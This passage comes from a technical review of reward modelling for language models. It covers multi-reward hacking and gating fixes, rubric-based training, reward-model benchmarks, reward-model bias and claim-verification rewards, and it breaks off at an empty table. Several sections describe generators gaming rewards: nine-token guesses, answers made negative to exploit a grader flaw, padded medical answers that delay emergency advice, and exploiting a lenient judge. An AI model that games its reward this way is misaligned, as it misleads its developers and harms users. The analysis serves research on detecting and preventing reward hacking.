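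COVER also takes time to work. In a programming task where the pass rate declined gradually, COVER reduced the fall from 0.141 to 0.090. In a summarisation task, coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, and COVER ended no better than the weighted sum. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy.

### Multi-reward hacking

*Multi-Reward Hacking* starts from the fact that some rewards are easier to earn than others. For example, a generator can always write a short answer, even when it can't write a correct one. The paper treats correctness as the primary reward and brevity as the auxiliary reward, and analyses a generator that chooses between three actions: one that earns nothing, one that aims for the auxiliary reward, and one that aims for the primary reward.

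Two numbers describe the task. Compatibility, $c$, is the probability that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for both useful actions. The success rate, $q$, is the probability that an attempt at the primary reward succeeds when the response does not earn both. With $c = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, the possible outcomes are:

| Aim | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
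|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 |

If the reward is a plain sum, aiming for the auxiliary reward earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 = 1.10$ on average, and aiming for the primary reward earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.81 = 1.01$. For any rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the gap is

$$(1-c)(1-q)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

Here that is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$. The whole gap comes from the 9% of cases when the attempt at the primary reward fails. If the true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, aiming at brevity is worth 0.19 and aiming at correctness is worth 0.83. Training on the sum would therefore favor the much worse action.

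#### The theorem and its assumptions

According to the paper's theorem, GRPO ends up always choosing the auxiliary-favouring action, whatever the generator's initial preferences. The theorem assumes that:

- The rule treats the rewards symmetrically, never lowers the total when one of them rises, and pays more for one success than for none.
- Both $c$ and $q$ are below 1.
- The three actions are the only ones available, each has its own adjustable probability, and there is only one prompt.
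- Every update equals its exact average, without sampling noise.

The result describes where training ends but gives little information about how long it takes. In one calculation with $c = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, the generator started with 45% of its probability on the primary-favouring action and 5% on the auxiliary-favouring one. Its true reward rose at first, and the auxiliary-favouring action took about 10,000 updates to reach 99% probability. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the generator started with 80% of its probability on the action that earns nothing, 19% on the primary-favouring action and 1% on the auxiliary-favouring action, which took about a million updates to reach 99%.

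The restriction to three actions matters more. Suppose the generator could also learn to solve problems briefly, earning both rewards 60% of the time and only the brevity reward otherwise. Under a plain sum, that action would earn 1.6, more than either useful action in the theorem. The theorem excludes it by assuming that both useful actions have the same chance of earning both rewards.

#### What happened in training

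The main experiments used maths problems and GRPO without a KL penalty. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was a response of fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that the generator solves at least once in four attempts:

| Training reward or method | pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
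| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Under four of these methods, the generator stopped solving problems and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent this, and a strong one kept the generator from learning much. The theorem does not cover all of these failures. Weighted sums and the minimum break its assumptions, and it applies to MO-GRPO only in special cases.

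Guessing was probably not the best strategy even for the plain sum. The guessing generator received a reward of about $1.000 + 0.207 = 1.207$ per response. If the generator trained with Trust-Anchored Gating replaced its long responses with short guesses, all its responses would be short and at least 33.2% would be correct, for a total of at least 1.332. Training settled on guessing anyway, probably because guessing was so easy to find. The minimum has the same flaw. It gives a long correct solution no reward, so it doesn't reward learning to solve the problem first and shortening the solution later.

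The setup favored guessing to an unusual degree because responses were limited to 512 tokens and the starting model averaged 497, so many of its solutions must have been cut off before the answer. The plain sum did much less harm in a test with Qwen3-30B and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The share of correct answers was 0.579, compared with 0.708 for training on correctness alone and 0.663 for Trust-Anchored Gating.

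A second auxiliary reward was given for any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Training on the plain sum made nearly all of Qwen3-4B's answers negative, and pass@4 fell to 0.041. Similarly, when the auxiliary reward in programming was given for running in under 60 milliseconds, training on the plain sum produced fast but wrong programs, and pass@4 was 0.350 instead of 0.593.

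*What Broke & Why* describes the same weakness in a reward for an agent that uses tools. The agent earned points for grounding its answer in retrieved material whether or not the answer was correct.

#### Trust-Anchored Gating

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) pays the auxiliary reward only when the response earns the primary one, which it calls the anchor. For a primary reward $R_P$ and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

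$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the bonus for earning both. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong response gets 0, a correct but long one gets 0.5, and a correct and short one gets 1. In the three-action example, aiming for correctness now earns an average of 0.505 and aiming for brevity earns 0.10. A second theorem shows that GRPO then converges to the primary-favouring action, provided that attempts at the primary reward sometimes succeed.

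For pass-or-fail rewards, this is the same as conditional credit apart from a constant factor, which GRPO's normalisation removes. TAG adds a way to choose the anchor. It trains a copy of the generator on each reward alone for 300 steps and measures each copy's per-token KL divergence from the starting model. The reward that produces the least divergence becomes the anchor, on the theory that exploiting a loophole takes the generator further from its normal behaviour. This method selected correctness in every reported test, but a developer would usually know already that correctness was the primary goal. Low divergence also does not prove that a reward is accurate.

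With the brevity reward, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581 on Qwen3-4B, against 0.220 for the plain sum. Compared with training on correctness alone, its responses were 44% shorter, but its pass@4 was about five points lower. The generator also gave short responses to problems it could not solve. About 71% of its responses were short but only 33% were both short and correct, so more than a third were short and wrong, even though such responses received no reward.

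TAG's advantage over the plain sum differed between two Llama models trained with a 128-token target. On Llama-3.2-3B, the plain sum led to guessing, with accuracy below 0.3, while TAG reached 0.657. On Llama-3.1-8B, the generator learned to reason within 128 tokens under the plain sum and the minimum, so accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.627 for TAG. Training on correctness alone gave 0.766 on both models, so TAG can't remove a real conflict between accuracy and length.

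### Applying these results to learned attribute scores

Nearly all the rewards in these experiments follow fixed rules. Lu and Jiang avoided learned reward models because scoring errors would add noise. Fixed rules make the experiments easier to interpret, but rules for length and running time also allow unusually easy shortcuts. A nine-token guess would probably get a low score from a learned helpfulness model, so a generator trained on that score would have to exploit something else.

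The covariance law still applies, because $r_m$ can be any bounded quantity, including true accuracy, even if no reward measures it. If the combined score covaries negatively with true accuracy, an update lowers accuracy to first order even if the learned correctness score rises. Highly correlated learned scores, like helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, will tend to rise together and may hide the drop in accuracy. A developer could check for this by having people grade the accuracy of several responses to each prompt and comparing the grades with the combined score.

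TAG is harder to transfer because, as with other forms of conditional credit, a learned correctness score can let a persuasive false answer through.

#### Evidence from rubrics

Rubric-based training is closer to training on learned attribute scores. A language model judges each response against a checklist, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the items the response satisfies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for the user. The responses also became four times as long. In one case, advice to call emergency services appeared only after more than 2,000 characters.

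The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. As in the three-action model, the generator could make up for missing the hard part by earning easier points.

They then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Their full method, ProRubric, also cancels a group's credit if the response fails seriously, for example by delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the checklists. Both scores were higher than the weighted sum's, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still well below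 the untrained model's. A language model applied all these criteria, so the scores are not clinicians' own judgements.

The harm also depended on the subject. Two language models, one of which had applied the criteria, compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed about science.

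An inaccurate judge could cause a similar decline without any conflict between criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and also scored its responses with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and averaged 28.2 late in training, while the training judge's score kept rising. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's late average from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions.

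Both causes probably contribute. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge became more lenient than the stronger judge as training went on, which suggests that the generator was exploiting the training judge's mistakes. But grouping the criteria helped without changing their content, so how they are combined must also matter. Randomly dropping rewards doesn't remove the incentive to pursue an easy one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Qwen3-4B still learned to write short guesses when the brevity reward was dropped half the time.

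Other rubric methods also change how points are combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that estimates a response's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures. Compared with GRPO using summed points, this method raised scores on hard and very hard medical and science criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points.

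#### Introducing 15 criteria in stages

A developer can delay the easy objectives instead of changing the rule. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to score responses on 15 criteria, including accuracy, helpfulness, candour and creativity. They used a 50-step trial run to rank the criteria from hardest to easiest, treating a criterion as hard if its score improved little or fluctuated a lot. Creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity were among the hardest, and helpfulness and ethical compliance were among the easiest.

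PPO training then began with the hardest criterion and added the others one by one, keeping the earlier ones in the reward. The next criterion entered once scores on the current ones stayed close to their best values, or after 100 steps at the latest. Within each stage, a criterion with score $r$ had a weight proportional to $e^{1-r}$, so lower scores got more weight. Two criteria scoring 0.2 and 0.8 would have weights of about 65% and 35%.

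GPT-5 graded the results on 16 benchmarks that were separate from the 15 training criteria:

| Model | Before training | All 15 criteria from the start | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.78 | 39.32 | 44.81 |
| Llama3-8B | 52.38 | 57.59 | 62.93 |

Much of this lead comes from two benchmark columns based on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. On Qwen3-0.6B, STAGE scored 88.95 and 63.92 on them, compared with 54.32 and 5.45 for training on all criteria at once. Without those columns, the averages are 40.3 for STAGE and 40.7 for all criteria at once. The corresponding averages on Llama3-8B are 60.6 and 59.4. A version of STAGE with adaptive weights but no stability checks or difficulty ranking scored 88.24 and 51.47 on the two columns. The weights may therefore explain much of the gain, but Tong and colleagues did not test them with all 15 criteria present from the start.

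The difficulty ranking raised the average score on Qwen3-0.6B from 42.22 to 44.81. This fits the idea that easy rewards can crowd out hard ones. But the experiment had no random or reversed order for comparison, and each result came from a single run.

Training on all 15 judged criteria at once improved 14 of the 16 benchmarks on both models and caused no general collapse like the ones with brevity. Tong and colleagues did not report how each criterion changed after new ones were added, so smaller losses are possible. Accuracy, for example, could have declined while an average rose.

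## Measuring the accuracy of reward models

All of these methods depend on the reward model's scores being roughly right, so developers usually test a reward model before training a generator on it. A benchmark measures the reward model's accuracy on responses whose order of quality is known. Such a test takes minutes, while a training run can take days. But the test covers only responses collected in advance, and the generator will write different ones.

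### RewardBench and RM-Bench

*RewardBench*, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2024, has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. The rejected response often has a specific flaw, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. The main categories are chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. According to Ai2's announcement, three of the five leading models at launch were chat models trained with DPO. Within months, the largest HelpSteer2 model was close to the maximum score.

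*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmarks often take the good response from a strong language model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of RM-Bench's responses, good and bad. For chat, the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The harmful responses in the safety category came from an uncensored Llama model.

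The errors can be as small as one word. For example, a correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one says quantum entanglement. A reward model called URM scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66.

Each response also comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that gave higher scores only for more elaborate style would get 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal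 ones and 0% on the hard ones.

| Reward model | Output | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | One score | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | Several scores | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (HelpSteer2) | Several scores | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 40 million pairs | One score | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

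The first three rows show Liu and colleagues' results from 2024. The Skywork model had the highest average but did worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons. Among the top 20 models, excluding chat models trained with DPO, the three best scores on the hard comparisons came from Nemotron and two versions of URM, which all predict attributes. This is consistent with the idea that a separate verbosity score keeps length out of the other scores, although these models also differ from the rest in size and training data.

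The last row comes from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). With enough good preference data, a single-score model learned to resist these style cues almost completely, so separate scores are not necessary for this.

For a model with several scores, Liu and colleagues define accuracy by comparing two responses' scores element by element. This definition doesn't specify which response wins when each scores higher on some attributes. For example, a short correct answer should score higher than a long wrong one on correctness but lower on verbosity, so another rule has to decide the winner. A multi-objective reward model's benchmark result therefore depends on its scalarization, the rule that combines its attribute scores into one, as well as on the scores themselves.

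### PPE: human votes and checkable answers

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two kinds of data. One of them is a set of 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes came from 6,120 people.

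The second kind has checkable answers. Four language models answered questions from five existing tests of knowledge, science, maths, programming and instruction-following, with 32 attempts per question. The researchers mostly kept questions where 10% to 90% of the attempts were right, which left 2,555 sets of responses. The reward model therefore has to distinguish right from wrong answers by the same language model, much as it would in training.

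On pairs from this second part, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, was 69% accurate. ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both scored 61%, the same as Skywork's single-score model with 8 billion parameters. Nemotron was only 49% accurate on programming pairs, no better than guessing, even though it has an output labelled "correctness" with a large weight in its total score.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using four responses per prompt in most categories, one right and three wrong, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time. A reward model that scores the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time would rank it first only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$) if its mistakes were independent.

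The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions from real conversations, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. The prompts fall into six categories: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Ties are questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores.

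#### How the factuality questions were labelled

The factuality category has 475 prompts. Nine language models answered them, sometimes normally and sometimes with an instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers assembled sets of one accurate and three inaccurate answers. As a check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which it disagreed with GPT-4o, and spot-checked others.

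A high factuality score therefore means that a reward model usually agrees with two language models about which answer is accurate. Their judgement is not the same as checking each claim against a source, and a misconception they share would pass the filter. Dropping the questions they disagreed on probably also removed some of the hardest ones. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors made on request, but using only natural errors would have left too few questions.

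#### Models with one score, several scores or a written judgement

The table compares some of the leading models. Here, a language model judge reads the responses and either picks the best or rates each one. The researchers tried both methods and reported whichever worked better.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Precise instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | One score | 84.6% | 66.3% | 84.1% |
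| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 87.2% | 54.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5% | 61.9% | 79.5% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Several scores | 78.5% | 37.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7% | 41.9% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | One score | 76.7% | 37.5% | 75.3% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | Several scores | 68.8% | 45.0% | 73.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | One score | 69.9% | 42.5% | 73.1% |

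QRM, a larger version of Dorka's quantile model, ranked eighth, the highest of the models with several attribute scores. The fairest comparisons are between models with the same base. QRM scored 1.8 points higher on factuality than the second Skywork model built on Gemma, and URM scored 1.1 points lower than the Skywork model built on Llama. With 475 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so both differences could be due to chance. Predicting several attributes seems to have made little difference to how well these models recognised factual errors.

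The choice of training data mattered much more. Malik and colleagues trained single-score reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best one using the Tulu preference data scored 75.4% on factuality, while the best one using Skywork's data scored 62.5%. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because GPT-4o produced both the Tulu preferences and the first set of factuality labels. Zhang and colleagues also blame a shortage of good data for the weakness of multi-objective reward models.

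#### The leading models in 2026

The best dedicated reward models in comparisons from 2026 still output a single score. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork model averaged 90.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 87.2% for a judge that applies learned rubrics. On RewardBench 2, the rubric judge did much better on questions that test following precise instructions (81.9% against 64.1%) but much worse on safety questions (72.4% against 96.7%).

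General-purpose language models are also strong judges. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converted RewardBench 2 into pairs of responses, on which GPT-5 scored 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 92.0%. These figures are not comparable with the four-way scores above, and newer models may do better.

Some judges now also use evidence. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model decide for each prompt whether to consult a reference answer, run code or work through a checklist before scoring. The paper reports that this consistently beats ordinary judges. It also makes the judge partly a verifier, so its accuracy depends on having a suitable reference or test.

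### Whether accuracy predicts a better generator

A benchmark is most informative when developers use the reward model the same way the benchmark does. Best-of-n sampling is similar to the benchmark, because in both the reward model picks one response from a fixed set. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each question in seven tests, and let 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six categories, factuality best predicted the quality of the chosen responses.

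PPO gave a different picture. The researchers trained the same generator with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. It scored 54.1 before this training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong ones, from the generator's own lineage | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
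| Three weak ones, from the same lineage | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine strong reward models, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, and the one that scored 68.5 led to a slightly lower PPO result of 59.8. A very low benchmark score was still a useful warning, since the worst reward model left the generator far below its starting point. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model over a variety of settings, which may have hidden some differences. If a generator improved and later began to exploit its reward model, the reported result would reflect only the improvement.

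#### The role of a shared base model

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO with them barely improved the Tulu generator. Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, but the differences in their later training were enough to cause this. Generators trained with the two reward models that used only Skywork data also did worse, because that data lacked the kind of prompts used in PPO.

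The cause is uncertain. In a separate analysis of 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. PPO, unlike best-of-n, also moves the generator towards new responses, where a mismatched reward model may be less reliable. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from their own generator's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

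Another accuracy benchmark would not have solved the problem. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE each correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 or higher. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 89.3%, produced a generator that reached only 56.4.

#### Human votes on the trained generators

Frick and colleagues examined the link using people's votes instead of automatic tests. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each model scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They used these scores to build preference pairs and trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one for each reward model. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and several baselines.

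The original Llama had an Arena score of 1178. The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original. The copy trained with ArmoRM scored 1189, and the one trained with Nemotron scored 1172. Both confidence intervals overlap with the original's, so neither multi-objective reward model clearly improved Llama.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. All nine reward models had high RewardBench scores, and within such a narrow group the ranking can easily reflect chance or fitting to the benchmark, so the correlation does not mean that a less accurate reward model is generally better. But developers use leaderboards to choose among top models, and in this case the leaderboard was misleading.

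PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on human votes was the best single predictor, and a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted more than its average accuracy, perhaps because a generator can exploit any weakness. However, PPE compared many measures on the same nine reward models, so the best measures would probably do less well on new models.

#### Other evidence from training runs

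RM-Bench also predicted training results better than RewardBench did, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.21, but the comparison used only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. In an experiment with 17 reward models and GRPO, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. A benchmark seems to predict results better when it resembles the generator's training task.

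The kinds of mistakes a reward model makes also matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better results on Arena Hard. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the generator's answers longer, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. This may be because RRM-32B more often chose the right response for the wrong reason. On the RewardBench 2 pairs that each judge got right, RRM-32B's explanation did not match the reference explanation 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when someone is upset about a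 failed presentation, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. Training would then reward bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded whether the judges' explanations matched them, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a more general reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but some errors do no harm in training and some even help. For example, misranking two responses that the generator almost never produces hardly affects its updates. Accuracy measures that account for these differences usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still only weakly.

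### Whether a "correctness" score measures correctness

These benchmarks all test how well a reward model ranks responses overall. They do not test whether a score labelled "correctness" or "honesty" measures that quality, and few studies have tested this directly. A good test would change one quality at a time. Correcting a factual error should raise the correctness score without changing the verbosity score, and padding a response should raise verbosity without changing correctness.

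Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's correctness and verbosity scores for the short and the detailed plain-text versions of right and wrong answers in RM-Bench. If the scores measured what their names suggest, right and wrong answers would separate along the correctness axis whatever their length. They separated clearly only in the safety category, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In maths and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

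The plots pool all the prompts, which may make the result look somewhat worse than it is. If correctness scores are generally lower for hard questions, the scores of right and wrong answers can overlap even when the right answer to each question scores higher than the wrong one. But within these pairs, Nemotron's combined score was higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time in maths and code.

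An "honesty" score is harder to validate. A response is honest if it reflects what the generator has learned and how certain it should be, but a rater sees only the text. A reward model trained on such ratings could reward phrases that sound candid, such as "I may be wrong", whether or not the doubt is warranted. None of the benchmarks described here tests an honesty score separately.

Attribute ratings do contain some distinct information when averaged over many raters. Chen and colleagues used participants' ratings to build profiles of language models on seven attributes. Scores on the different attributes correlated strongly, mostly because people who thought a model was good rated it highly on everything. After the researchers removed this shared impression, the remaining differences still helped predict which models appealed to people who cared about a given attribute. However, the factuality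 ratings measured only how factual a model seemed to participants, since nobody had checked the models' claims.

### Social bias in reward models

An overall score can also hide biases that work in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on safety, morality, ethics and social stereotypes, and examined five in depth, including ArmoRM.

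The WinoGender test compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun. ArmoRM preferred the female version about 51% of the time, which made it the most neutral of the five models. The StereoSet test compares two continuations of a short text, one that matches a stereotype and one that contradicts it. On the gender items, ArmoRM preferred the stereotype about two thirds of the time, more often than any of the other four models, so using WinoGender alone would have missed this bias. ArmoRM also preferred stereotypes about occupations in about 61% of pairs.

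Averages across types of stereotype were just as misleading. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model preferred the stereotype in 64% of the gender pairs but rejected it in 57% of the race pairs and 60% of the religion pairs, so its overall preference rate of 51% looked neutral. Rejecting stereotypes is not always a sign of good judgement. The reward model InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time, although this changed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

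Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with better accuracy on safety, morality and ethics (0.80). They also correlated with less preference for stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), though this mostly reflected differences between families of base models. The correlation for gender (−0.37) was not statistically significant.

The results describe ArmoRM's combined reward, not its 19 attribute scores, so they don't show which attributes cause the bias or whether having several scores reduces or increases it. The results also depend on wording, since adding an explicit instruction changed between 9% and 32% of the WinoGender choices. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any generators, so it is unknown how much of this bias a generator would pick up in training.

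## Rewarding factuality by checking claims against sources

A learned correctness score like HelpSteer2's depends only on the text of the prompt and the response. If a response contains the false claim that Apollo 11 landed on 16 July 1969, the reward model can penalise the error only if its parameters contain the right date, or if false answers in its training data usually looked different from true ones. A verifier instead splits the response into claims, retrieves documents about each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the documents support it. The verifier retrieves its own evidence, unlike the factuality model in Fine-Grained RLHF.

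### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Researchers first built such verifiers to measure factuality and only later used them as rewards. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the response's factual precision, the share of these facts that a chosen source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

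Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in response $y$, and $C$ is the source, in this case Wikipedia. The sentence "Neil Armstrong, born in Ohio in 1930, was the second person on the Moon" might yield three facts, of which Wikipedia supports the first two, so the sentence scores 0.67. Scoring whole sentences would lose this detail, and about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

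Min and colleagues had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact, at about $4 per response. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which used a search engine, 71.5%. An automated check using retrieval and a language model estimated these scores with an error below 2%.

The formula gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the source shows whether each one is true. This is reasonable for biographies but less so for explanations or advice. The formula also does not measure how much a response leaves out. Precision was lower for facts that came later in a biography, so a generator could raise its score by stopping early.

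In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which covers more topics by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its language model. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) explain in *VERISCORE* that SAFE reuses FActScore's prompt for splitting text and adds two steps. One rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and the other drops claims that seem irrelevant. Processing 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and the fixed instructions for the two extra steps cost about $1.70. *FactAlign* (2024) got similar results from a cheaper source of evidence, using a Wikipedia retriever in place of Google. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 with SAFE's.

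Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions, advice and fiction. SAFE splits everything, so a sentence calling Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world also yields the trivial claim "Longwood House is a place". Such claims can distort the score. VeriScore also gives its language model the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need the rewriting step. Three annotators compared the two procedures' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of judgements.

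VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and checks it against up to ten results. In a sample of 320 claims that people checked this way, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a generator can lose as much for a true but obscure claim as for a false one.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
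|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | All | All, after rewriting and a relevance filter | Verifiable ones only |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

F1@K adds a measure of completeness to precision. If a response contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

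where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. The score is zero if $S$ is zero. With $K = 20$, a response with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. A response with four claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, and scores 0.33.

### FLAME: separate rewards for facts and instructions

Retrieval can improve training in two ways. It can supply better answers for the generator to imitate, or it can help judge the answers that the generator already writes. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested both on Llama 2 7B, again with biographies:

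| Training | Factual precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
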